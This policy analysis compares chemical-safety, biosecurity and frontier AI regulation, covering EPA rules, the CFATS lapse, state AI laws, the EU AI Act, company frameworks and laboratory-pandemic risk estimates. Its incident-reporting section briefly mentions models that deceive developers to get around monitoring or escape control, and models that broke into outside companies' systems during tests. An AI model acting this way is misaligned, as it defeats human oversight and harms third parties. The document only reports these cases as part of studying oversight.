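EPA defends the proposal partly on grounds of consistency. The program's official page, *Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule*, lists "regulatory consistency" as one aim, and the proposal would bring the program closer to the Process Safety Management standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Congress gave this argument some support in 1990, when it told EPA to coordinate its accident rules with OSHA's. The two prevention standards were already nearly identical for Program 3, and documenting the same equipment twice adds little safety.

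However, OSHA exists to protect workers, while the Clean Air Act program also protects people who live near the facility. Workers are trained and paid to work near the hazard, but neighbors may not know it is there. Aligning the two rules makes sense where one precaution, such as good maintenance, protects both groups. It makes less sense for duties such as notifying the community, which OSHA had little reason to include in its standard.

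### Site security

The Risk Management Program covers accidents, while a separate program, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS), covered attacks on sites and theft from them for sixteen years. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up CFATS in 2007, and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later ran it.

Facilities reported their holdings of listed chemicals, and officials used the quantities and concentrations to decide which sites were high-risk. By 2023 they had designated about 3,200 of the country's 45,000 chemical facilities, or 7%, according to GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026. Each high-risk site had to write a security plan that met 18 performance standards, from fences to computer security. CISA was to inspect each site every two years and could order it to correct failures. That schedule would have covered half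 of the sites each year, a far higher rate than EPA achieved in its inspections for accident risks. But the program left out many facilities with dangerous chemicals. For instance, Congress had exempted public water systems, many of which store chlorine.

Congress had renewed the program's temporary legal authority before. In July 2023 the House passed another two-year renewal by 409 votes to 1, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate, which then left for its summer recess (Axios, *So long CFATS for now*, 2023). The authority expired on July 28. Four months later, Kelly Murray, CISA's head of chemical security, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that the country had no regulatory program in this field for the first time in 15 years.

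The lapse has lasted more than three years. The House bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025, and Paul has chaired the Senate committee responsible for the program since then. In August 2026 DHS confirmed that it still had no authority to make facilities report chemicals, accept inspections or carry out security plans. If Congress does not pass a renewal bill by early January 2027, members will have to introduce a new one.

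CISA's voluntary ChemLock program replaces some of the lost functions by offering companies free assessments, guidance and training, but CISA has cut most of the on-site assessments for lack of staff. Its chemical security staff fell from 214 at the end of fiscal year 2024 to 52 a year later. CISA drafted a new assessment of the sector's risks in February 2025 but has not released it. It last completed one in 2015.

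Companies cannot take over checking their staff against the federal terrorist watchlist, because only the government has access to the list. CISA was continuously checking about 500,000 people when its authority expired, and it had found 13 who were on the list. GAO regards the 13 as evidence of a real danger and recommended that CISA find ways for companies to vet people voluntarily. DHS rejected the recommendation, and GAO accepted that a voluntary scheme could raise complex legal and practical problems.

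The 13 matches are weak evidence in either direction. A person can be on a watchlist without planning anything, and the checks may have deterred others from applying. But the checks were cheap. CISA spent about $500,000 a year on them for about eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match, not counting the companies' own costs. If even one match in a hundred would otherwise have led to a serious attack, most people would consider the checks well worth the money.

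Nobody knows how much security has declined, because CISA has not assessed the effect of the lapse and no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that GAO could use. Comparing the same sites before and after 2023 would have helped show what security rules achieve, but the records needed may no longer be usable.

### Sales of explosives precursors

Some ordinary products contain chemicals that people have used to make bombs. EU Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, controls the sale of these chemicals and is the closest chemical counterpart to the customer checks on DNA orders.

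The regulation prohibits sales of certain substances to the general public above set concentrations, though member states may issue licenses. For example, the public can still buy dilute hydrogen peroxide for bleaching hair, while concentrated solutions are for professionals. A seller who supplies a restricted product to a business must check the buyer's identity, line of business and intended use, and keep the record for 18 months. Sellers of these and a second group of chemicals must report suspicious transactions, large losses and thefts within 24 hours. Online marketplaces must also help prevent illegal sales and report suspicious ones.

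These duties resemble those of a DNA supplier under the November 2026 US policy. The US policy is stricter on record-keeping and testing, but the European rule covers every seller and buyer, whether or not they have a grant. The European rule is also harder to apply. Software can examine a DNA sequence, but a buyer's plans for a common chemical cannot be told from the chemical itself, so the seller has to judge the customer.

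The United States has no general equivalent to the EU regulation on explosives precursors. In 2007 Congress instructed the Department of Homeland Security to regulate sales of ammonium nitrate, a fertilizer used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The department proposed a rule in 2011 but never completed it. The EU regulation required the European Commission to evaluate the system by February 2026.

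### Toxicity

The weapons, accident and security rules deal with sudden harm. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) in the United States and REACH, the EU's regulation on registering, evaluating, authorizing and restricting chemicals, deal mainly with the slow effects of exposure. The two laws differ over who must produce the evidence.

A company that wants to sell 50 tonnes a year of a new solvent in the United States must notify EPA at least 90 days before it starts manufacturing and pay a fee, which EPA set at $37,000 in 2024 for all but small businesses. It submits whatever safety data it has, but the law does not prescribe a minimum set of tests. EPA must then decide whether the solvent is likely to present an unreasonable risk, and can restrict it or order tests if it knows too little. Since Congress amended the law in 2016, companies have had to wait for that decision. Before then,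 they could start manufacturing if EPA did not act within 90 days.

In the EU the company must register the solvent before selling it, under the regulation's "no data, no market" principle. The duty starts at one tonne a year, and the required tests increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. At 50 tonnes the company must also write a chemical safety report showing how people can use the solvent safely. No official approves it first. The European Chemicals Agency confirms that the file is complete, but it checks the quality of only some files and commonly finds gaps in them.

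The American system therefore requires regulators to make an official decision on new chemicals but guarantees them little data. Companies must provide more data under the European system, which requires no official decision. Which system is stricter depends on whether a regulator's judgment or a company's test results better protect people.

The American and European systems differ more clearly in how they treat old chemicals. When the American inventory opened in the 1970s, about 62,000 substances already on the market entered it without review. EPA can restrict one of these only after showing that it presents an unreasonable risk, which a federal court's 1991 ruling on asbestos made very difficult until the 2016 amendments. By the end of 2024, EPA had issued final restrictions for five of the first ten chemicals it evaluated under the amended law. REACH required registration of both old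 and new chemicals, with deadlines that ran until 2018, so companies had to supply data even on substances they had sold for decades.

Both laws face changes. In September 2025 EPA proposed to judge each use of a chemical separately instead of deciding on the chemical as a whole, which would let it clear some uses and restrict others. EPA's power to charge companies for part of the cost of these reviews was due to expire at the end of September 2026, but a stopgap spending law extended it (Bergeson, 2026, *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*). The European Commission planned to propose a revision of REACH by the end of 2025 but missed that date.

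TSCA also covers part of synthetic biology. A company that wants to commercialize certain microbes containing genetic material from different genera must notify EPA at least 90 days before doing so, much as it would for a solvent. This applies whether or not the company has federal funding. A private firm can therefore have to notify EPA about the safety of an engineered industrial microbe that makes enzymes, even though no federal rule requires its DNA supplier to screen the order for concerns about the customer's intentions.

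### Inspectors and accident records

Applying "the same rules as chemicals" to DNA or AI could mean annual inspections, as at upper-tier Seveso sites, or no security rules, as at American chemical plants since 2023. The newer regimes for DNA and AI, however, lack two things that the older chemical regimes have.

Chemical controls include international inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons, as the chemical treaty bans chemical ones, but it has no inspectorate. Negotiators spent years on a plan for verifying it, and the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. No treaty gives inspectors a right to enter DNA suppliers, pathogen laboratories or AI companies. Chemical weapons are in some ways easier to inspect, because a military-scale program needs plants and tonnes of material that inspectors can count, while a dangerous virus can be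 kept in a vial.

The other is a long record of accidents. Facilities in the Risk Management Program must report five years of accidents with each plan, and EPA used these reports to count an average of about 190 releases a year between 2010 and 2019. Companies blamed equipment failure for 57% of nearly 1,500 reported accidents and human error for 37%. EU countries have reported major accidents to a shared database since the 1980s. The Select Agent Program's yearly count of releases is the closest biological equivalent, and DNA suppliers have nothing similar.

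The chemical record still omits near misses, because it counts a release only if it kills or injures someone, causes significant damage or forces people to evacuate or shelter. It is also little help in measuring the effect of any one rule, because accidents are rare. With 190 releases a year at about 11,400 facilities, the average facility has a 1.7% chance of one in a given year, compared with a 2.5% chance of an EPA inspection at the 2019 rate. If a new duty applied to 600 average facilities and prevented a fifth of their accidents, they would have about eight a year instead of ten, but chance alone would move the number by about three in either direction.

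EPA's 2026 proposal would remove requirements unless "specific data" show that they reduce accidental releases. In this example, the agency would need many years of reports to detect a real 20% improvement, but it has rewritten the rule three times since 2017.

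## Frontier AI rules and company commitments

American accident rules apply to a chemical plant once it holds a set amount of a listed substance. Laws on frontier AI similarly apply once a developer has used a set amount of computing to train a model. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws since September 2025, and the European Union's AI Act has rules for the most capable models as well as for everyday uses of AI. Congress has enacted nothing comparable. Otherwise, the United States relies on company promises and a federal review process whose terms are unpublished.

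### Compute and revenue

The three states share most of their definitions. California's SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to the AGORA database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and 100,000 such chips running at full speed would need about 12 days.

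Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers", those whose revenue, together with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

Compute is a convenient trigger because a company knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and nobody has to agree on what the finished model can do. But compute measures hazard less directly than tonnes of chlorine do. Developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of compute, so a model below the threshold today may be able to do what only models above it could do two years ago. California's legislators acknowledged in the statute that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. They required the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by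 January 1, 2027.

Revenue doesn't measure hazard. Suppose two companies train equally capable models with 2 × 10²⁶ operations each, but one earned $2 billion last year and the other $100 million. Both must publish basic facts about a new model and report serious incidents, but only the company with $2 billion in revenue must publish a safety framework. In all three states, the fines for breaking these duties apply only to large frontier developers, so the smaller company could fail to report an incident without facing these fines.

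An official who wants equal residual risk would object to this, while one who wants equal marginal cost might accept it, because the cost of a safety department is largely fixed and so burdens small firms more, as in DNA screening. But the marginal-cost argument supports lighter duties for small developers much better than it supports duties without penalties.

### What counts as catastrophic

California defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or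 user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, so it partly depends on uplift, meaning how much more likely a person is to cause harm with the model than with the tools they already have.

New York and Illinois use the same numbers, as did the July version of a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026). The figure of 50 came out of legislative bargaining. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the line at more than 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The legislators also don't seem to have tried to make the two halves of the definition equivalent. At $10 million per life, a little below the values US agencies now use, 50 deaths equal $500 million, so property damage must cost about twice as much as the deaths before it counts.

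The states gave a number for the size of the harm but not for its probability. A company has to decide for itself whether a 1% or a 0.01% chance of killing 51 people is "material". The July 2026 policy on dangerous biological research likewise gives no number for "non-trivial likelihood".

The duty to report incidents is narrower than the definition of catastrophic risk suggests. It covers four events:

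1. someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) without permission, and this leads to death or injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
4. outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

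A company whose most capable model was stolen would not have to report the theft until someone was hurt. A laboratory in the Select Agent Program must report a missing vial, and a European seller of explosives precursors must report a large theft within 24 hours, whether or not anyone has been hurt. If someone used a model to help make a weapon that killed 20 people, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report, because the deaths were below the threshold of 50 and it had never lost control of the model. EPA counts a chemical release as an accident if it injures one person. Under the AI rules' definitions, developers would probably not have had to report the several cases in 2026 in which models broke into outside companies' systems during tests.

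### Three state laws

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's version is the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate). Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly).

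| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Registration from January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
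| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
| Who can sue for these fines | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

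The main duty in each state is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". In it, the company explains how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does in response, how it protects its models from theft, and how it manages risks from models that it uses only internally. Companies set their own thresholds. A company would comply if it set a lenient threshold and kept to it, but could be fined for missing a demanding one, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

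When a company releases a new model, it must publish a report by the day of release, and a large developer must include summaries of its risk assessments. No official has to read the report first. The rule covers only releases, so a company can use a powerful model for its own research for months without publishing anything about it. Large developers send the state a summary of any risk assessments for those models, normally every three months, but these summaries are confidential and exempt from public records laws.

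SB 53 also protects employees who work on safety. A company may not punish them for reporting a substantial danger to the authorities, and large developers must provide a channel for anonymous internal reports. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. These protections may matter more than the fines, because an attorney general has few other ways to learn what happens inside an AI company. The Illinois law contains similar protections, but the RAISE Act has none.

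New York loosened its rules before they took effect. The governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and a negotiated amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million and replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Here consistency was a reason to loosen the rules. But New York kept its 72-hour deadline, and Illinois copied that deadline instead of California's 15 days.

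New York and Illinois also require large developers to register. To develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, a company must file details of its ownership and contacts and pay a share of the regulator's costs. This resembles a license, except that the state does not assess the company's safety first. The penalty for operating without a filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

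Illinois is the first state to mandate independent audits, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The draft of California's SB 53 with the 100-person threshold would have required audits from 2030, to give a new auditing profession time to grow, but the state dropped the requirement. Under the Illinois law, neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

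The auditor determines whether the company met the section's requirements, including following its own framework, and assesses its internal controls, but does not judge whether the model is safe. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, as public companies do for their financial audits. Even so, an annual check by someone with access to the documents provides much stronger oversight than the California system, in which the state relies mostly on what companies and their employees choose to disclose.

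The state laws will also start to produce incident records like those chemical regulators have had for decades. California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized, aggregated information about incidents every year from January 1, 2027. New York's first report is due a year later and Illinois's a year after that. Because the states define an incident narrowly, the first reports may be nearly empty, which would be weak evidence that little went wrong.

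### The EU AI Act

The European Union sets its compute threshold ten times lower. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate models below that line on other grounds, such as how many businesses use them. The Act has no revenue test and no minimum number of deaths. A company with $50 million in revenue that trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have all the European duties for such models but none under the three state laws.

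Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" and protect the models against theft. Under the act's general definition, an incident that leads to one person's death is serious.

Companies can show that they comply with the EU's rules by following a detailed code of practice from July 2025. Most of the large developers signed at least its safety chapter, although Meta refused. The code asks signatories to write a safety framework much like the one California requires, and to report the theft of a model within five days even if nobody has been hurt. The four risks it singles out are weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. According to the Congressional Research Service, the framework OpenAI published in May 2026 covers the same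 four, which suggests that European rules already influence what American companies write in their frameworks.

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It has had these powers for only four months, which is too short to show how it will use them.

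The Commission's fines, if it uses them, are far more severe than any state's. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum would be $300 million. California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million, less than an hour of that company's revenue.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an emerging consensus on frontier AI rules that centers on writing and publishing safety frameworks. There is more agreement on the form of the rules than on how strict they should be. The consensus developed even though the US federal government had opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

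### Federal review and the three bills

The federal government has since become more involved, though not through a statute. In August 2026 the White House met with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia to discuss a framework for government review of frontier models before launch, and had no plans to publish the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Two days later Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported complaints from smaller developers. In September a coalition asked the administration to release the framework so that Congress could draw on it when writing a law, and argued that the public must be able to oversee any government mechanism for reviewing models (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*,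 2026).

Because the framework is unpublished, outsiders cannot tell what a model has to do to pass the review, or whether a company could refuse the review and release its model anyway. They therefore cannot compare this part of the regime with the others. It could be the strictest rule on AI anywhere or a voluntary arrangement between companies and the White House. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, wants any attempt to restrict a model to come with mandatory disclosures, access to the courts and perhaps a congressional override. Pathogen laboratories and chemical companies already have published rules, and there seems to be little reason for AI developers not to have them too.

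*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main AI proposals in Congress and finds that under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations and the government could block dangerous models. All three would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Would a company need approval before release? | Who would test the model | Status in early December 2026 |
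| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Yes, a license for each advanced model | Independent verification organizations | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | No license, but models must meet federal standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block release | Government evaluators inside the company | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No; the government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organizations | Revised version of a July bill |

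Whether a company needs approval largely determines what happens when a regulator is slow. Under MONITOR, a company would have to wait for the regulator's approval. Under FRONTIER, it could presumably go ahead unless the regulator objected. Since 2016, US law has also made manufacturers of new chemicals wait for EPA's decision. Waiting protects the public when the regulator is overworked, but the delay burdens developers and their customers, as microbiologists with suspended projects have found.

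Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three, even though it would not require a license. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, which none of the state laws requires. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. The main weakness is that most of the measures would start only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

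MONITOR may also change less than it appears to. Hashim says it would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. If that is right, rejecting MONITOR would leave developers with much the same approval process, but without published criteria.

SAFE has one Republican backer, Maloy. The July version of FRONTIER was also bipartisan, backed by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and four cosponsors, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill. All three bills will have to be reintroduced when the next Congress begins in January.

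### Company frameworks

Company frameworks came before the laws and are more precise in one respect. Legislators use compute to decide which companies to cover, while companies test what a model can do to decide how much protection it needs. These tests come closer than compute to measuring the hazard itself.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, classes a model as "High" capability in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help people with basic technical training create known biological or chemical threats. The company commits to having sufficient safeguards before releasing such a model. "Critical" capability, such as enabling an expert to create a dangerous new kind of threat, also requires safeguards during development. The safeguards are mainly meant to prevent people from using the model for weapons and to prevent its theft.

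In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security and deployment protections. It had not established that the model crossed its threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. The decision placed the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe, whereas regulators working under American chemical law have usually had to show that an existing chemical is dangerous before restricting it.

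The weakness of these frameworks is that the same company sets the threshold, runs the test, interprets the result and bears the cost if its model crosses the threshold. Some companies invite outside checks. The Congressional Research Service reports that OpenAI has offered up to $50,000 to people who can defeat ChatGPT's biological safeguards. NIST is to test DNA suppliers in a similar way, but its testers work for the government, and a supplier that fails could lose its federally funded customers.

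Companies can also change their frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. Under SB 53, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not prevent such changes, and the public may learn of one only after it has taken effect.

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed that governments require frontier developers to test their models, reduce catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. Like the DNA companies that want mandatory screening, a company that already does these things has a commercial reason to want its competitors to do them too.

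### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

Duball reported on September 30, 2026, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" centered on independent audits and internal controls. In early December, the companies and the White House task force set the first deadlines. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by December 31, and the dates for control standards and board reviews fall in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

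The accord would bring in auditors a year before the Illinois law does, including at companies that have no other reason to hire one. But a company that misses the deadline faces only embarrassment and White House disapproval. That disapproval may be a considerable threat while the White House reviews models before launch, though the threat could disappear if the president or the administration's attitude changes.

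Two companies have gone further and let outsiders work inside them. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that Anthropic would give six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station in large banks. It cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) described OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

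These evaluators probably see more than any American official does, and more than an Illinois auditor will have to see, but comparing them to bank examiners overstates their power. An examiner works for an agency that can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot send the examiner away. METR's staff can publish a warning, but they have access because the company agreed to it, and a company that disliked their findings could decline to renew the arrangement.

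### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). The delay was the most costly voluntary step so far. No incident had prompted it, and smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

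No law required the delay, so it is evidence that a company will sometimes voluntarily give up time for safety. The size of the safety benefit is less clear. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because other work continues in the meantime. That estimate excludes any benefit from six weeks of better security, which could be larger. One company's delay also does not slow its competitors.

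### When a promise becomes enforceable

State law gives some company promises legal force. In California, and soon in New York and Illinois, the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. The attorney general can also sue over materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

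If a company announced a six-week delay but secretly kept training, California's attorney general could argue that the announcement was a false statement about risk management and seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If the company announced after two weeks that it had changed its mind, there would be no false statement, and no violation unless the delay was part of its framework. Similarly, a company could openly abandon the White House accord without breaking these laws, but it would risk a penalty if it falsely claimed to have hired an auditor.

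Private citizens cannot sue for these fines in any of the three states. Employees who suffer retaliation can sue in California, but people injured by a model would have to rely on ordinary liability law, which the state acts do not change. Enforcement therefore depends on a few state lawyers, who must first learn that a company has broken its commitments, and on a European regulator that has only just received its powers.

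## Published estimates of the risks

Anyone can check the second premise of the consistency argument, that one regime is stricter than another, by reading the rules. The third premise, that the risk under the looser regime is at least as large, depends on estimates of the risks. Researchers have estimated these risks by counting past accidents, multiplying together rates taken from small samples, surveying forecasters and running experiments. Estimates for chemicals rely mostly on accident counts, while estimates for AI rely almost entirely on forecasts and experiments.

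### Accident records

Since 2020, companies in the United States have had to tell the Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency, about any accidental release that kills or seriously injures someone or does substantial property damage. According to Inside Climate News' *Chemical Accidents Rise, Analysis Shows, as Trump Administration Proposes Weakening Safety Rules*, the Board's reports cover more than 650 accidents between April 2020 and May 2026. Of these, 103 killed at least one person, or about 17 a year.

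EPA and its critics disagree about whether accidental releases are rising. Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, a nonprofit that works with former officials, counted 83 releases in 2021 and 131 in 2025. An EPA spokesperson told Inside Climate News that accidental releases fell significantly between 2014 and 2023. Both could be right, because EPA's figures cover only facilities in its Risk Management Program and end in 2023, before most of the rise. The rise of 48 is too large to be chance, since two counts of this size would normally differ by about 15. But the reporting duty was new in 2021 and some companies may not have known about it, so better reporting could explain part of the rise.

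The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) reports that 335 accidents between 2014 and 2023 affected people or property beyond the site. That is about a 0.3% chance a year for the average facility in EPA's program, compared with 1.7% for reportable releases of any kind.

Rates like this describe ordinary accidents well but not disasters. On the night of December 2, 1984, methyl isocyanate gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, exposing more than 500,000 people. The official count of immediate deaths was 2,259. The state government later confirmed 3,787, and other estimates exceed 16,000. If each fatal accident in the American records killed one person, it would take more than 220 years of such accidents to cause 3,787 deaths.

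Near-disasters are also recorded as ordinary accidents. A series of explosions at a Philadelphia refinery in 2019 released more than 5,000 pounds of hydrofluoric acid, which can kill within minutes, and caused an estimated $750 million in damage. The Chemical Safety Board credited favorable winds with sparing the surrounding neighborhood.

Deliberate attacks are rarer and harder to average. In March 1995 members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on Tokyo subway trains, injuring thousands of people and killing 14, one of whom died in 2020. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) attributes most terrorism injuries in Japan over several decades to this group. It also cites a list of 42 bioterrorism incidents worldwide between 1972 and 2014, many of them hoaxes or threats. The only fatal incident was the 2001 anthrax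 letters, which killed five people.

The record of five deaths in four decades may understate the risk. According to earlier research that Millett and Snyder-Beattie use, a biological or chemical attack that kills ten times as many people is only about a third as likely. An attack that kills 1,000 people would then contribute about three times as many expected deaths as one that kills 100. If the pattern continued, most expected deaths would come from attacks larger than any on record. Nobody knows whether it continues, since the data contain very few large attacks.

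Laboratory accidents are better documented than attacks but less well documented than chemical accidents. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler et al., 2013), American laboratories sent the CDC 639 reports of releases between 2004 and 2010. Eleven involved infected workers, none of whom died or infected anyone else. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts more than 50 documented accidental exposures to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016, including a smallpox outbreak linked to a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and SARS outbreaks linked to laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. These caused few deaths in total.

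Experts do not generally agree that any pandemic began in a laboratory. Some researchers attribute the 1977 influenza epidemic to a laboratory accident, and the origin of COVID-19 is disputed. Estimates of the risk must therefore combine the observed infections with assumptions about what a more dangerous virus would do.

### Calculating the risk of a laboratory pandemic

The best-known calculation appeared two months after the US government paused gain-of-function funding in 2014. In it, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, considered influenza viruses that scientists had modified to spread between mammals. It has four steps:

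1. American records showed four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory operating for one year). That is about 0.2% per laboratory-year.
2. Models of influenza suggested a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start an uncontrolled outbreak. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.
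3. Past influenza pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, and the modified virus might kill between 1% and 60% of the people it infected.
4. Multiplying everything gives 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

In the third step of their estimate, Lipsitch and Inglesby give 2 million deaths as the low end for a pandemic, but 1% of 24% of 7 billion people is about 17 million. Their final figure of 2,000 expected deaths fits 17 million, so the error doesn't change their conclusion.

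Most of the 700-fold range comes from the fatality rate, which alone varies by a factor of 60, so even a perfect register of laboratory accidents would leave most of the range in place. The infection rate is also uncertain. By chance alone, the same laboratories could easily have had anywhere from one to ten infections, which would put the rate between 0.05% and 0.5%.

Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote that their figures could be too high for reasons such as the extra precautions that most of these laboratories take. They wrote that the figures could also be too low. For example, the four infections happened at biosafety level 3, but the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other levels because the government did not publish separate totals.

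Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam who had done some of the disputed experiments, replied within weeks in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He pointed out that none of the reported infections involved a virus, so he started from a rate below one infection per 70,000 worker-years and reduced it for each precaution at his own facility.

| Fouchier's reason for reducing the risk | Reduction | Basis |
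| --- | --- | --- |
| Airtight cabinets, training and working in pairs | 10 times | Assumption |
| Vaccinated staff | About 3 times | Vaccine efficacy of 65% in healthy adults |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 times | Drug efficacy of about 80% |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 times | Assumption informed by earlier studies |
| Quarantine | 100 times | At most one contact instead of about 100 |
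| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 times | Assumption |

Together, these factors make the risk nearly three million times smaller. Fouchier concluded that his ten-worker facility would have an infection that spread to others far less than once in 33 billion years. Without the factors, his starting figures imply less than one such escape in 12,000 to 140,000 years. The 12,000-year figure is close to the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, so the dispute is almost entirely about the safety factors.

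Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called the first factor of ten arbitrary and objected to treating zero viral infections as proof of a low rate. When n trials produce no events, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n. Here that is 3/2,044, or 0.15% per laboratory-year, which is close to their original 0.2%. Many workers in the original data also already had vaccines and drugs, so reducing the rate again for those protections counts them twice.

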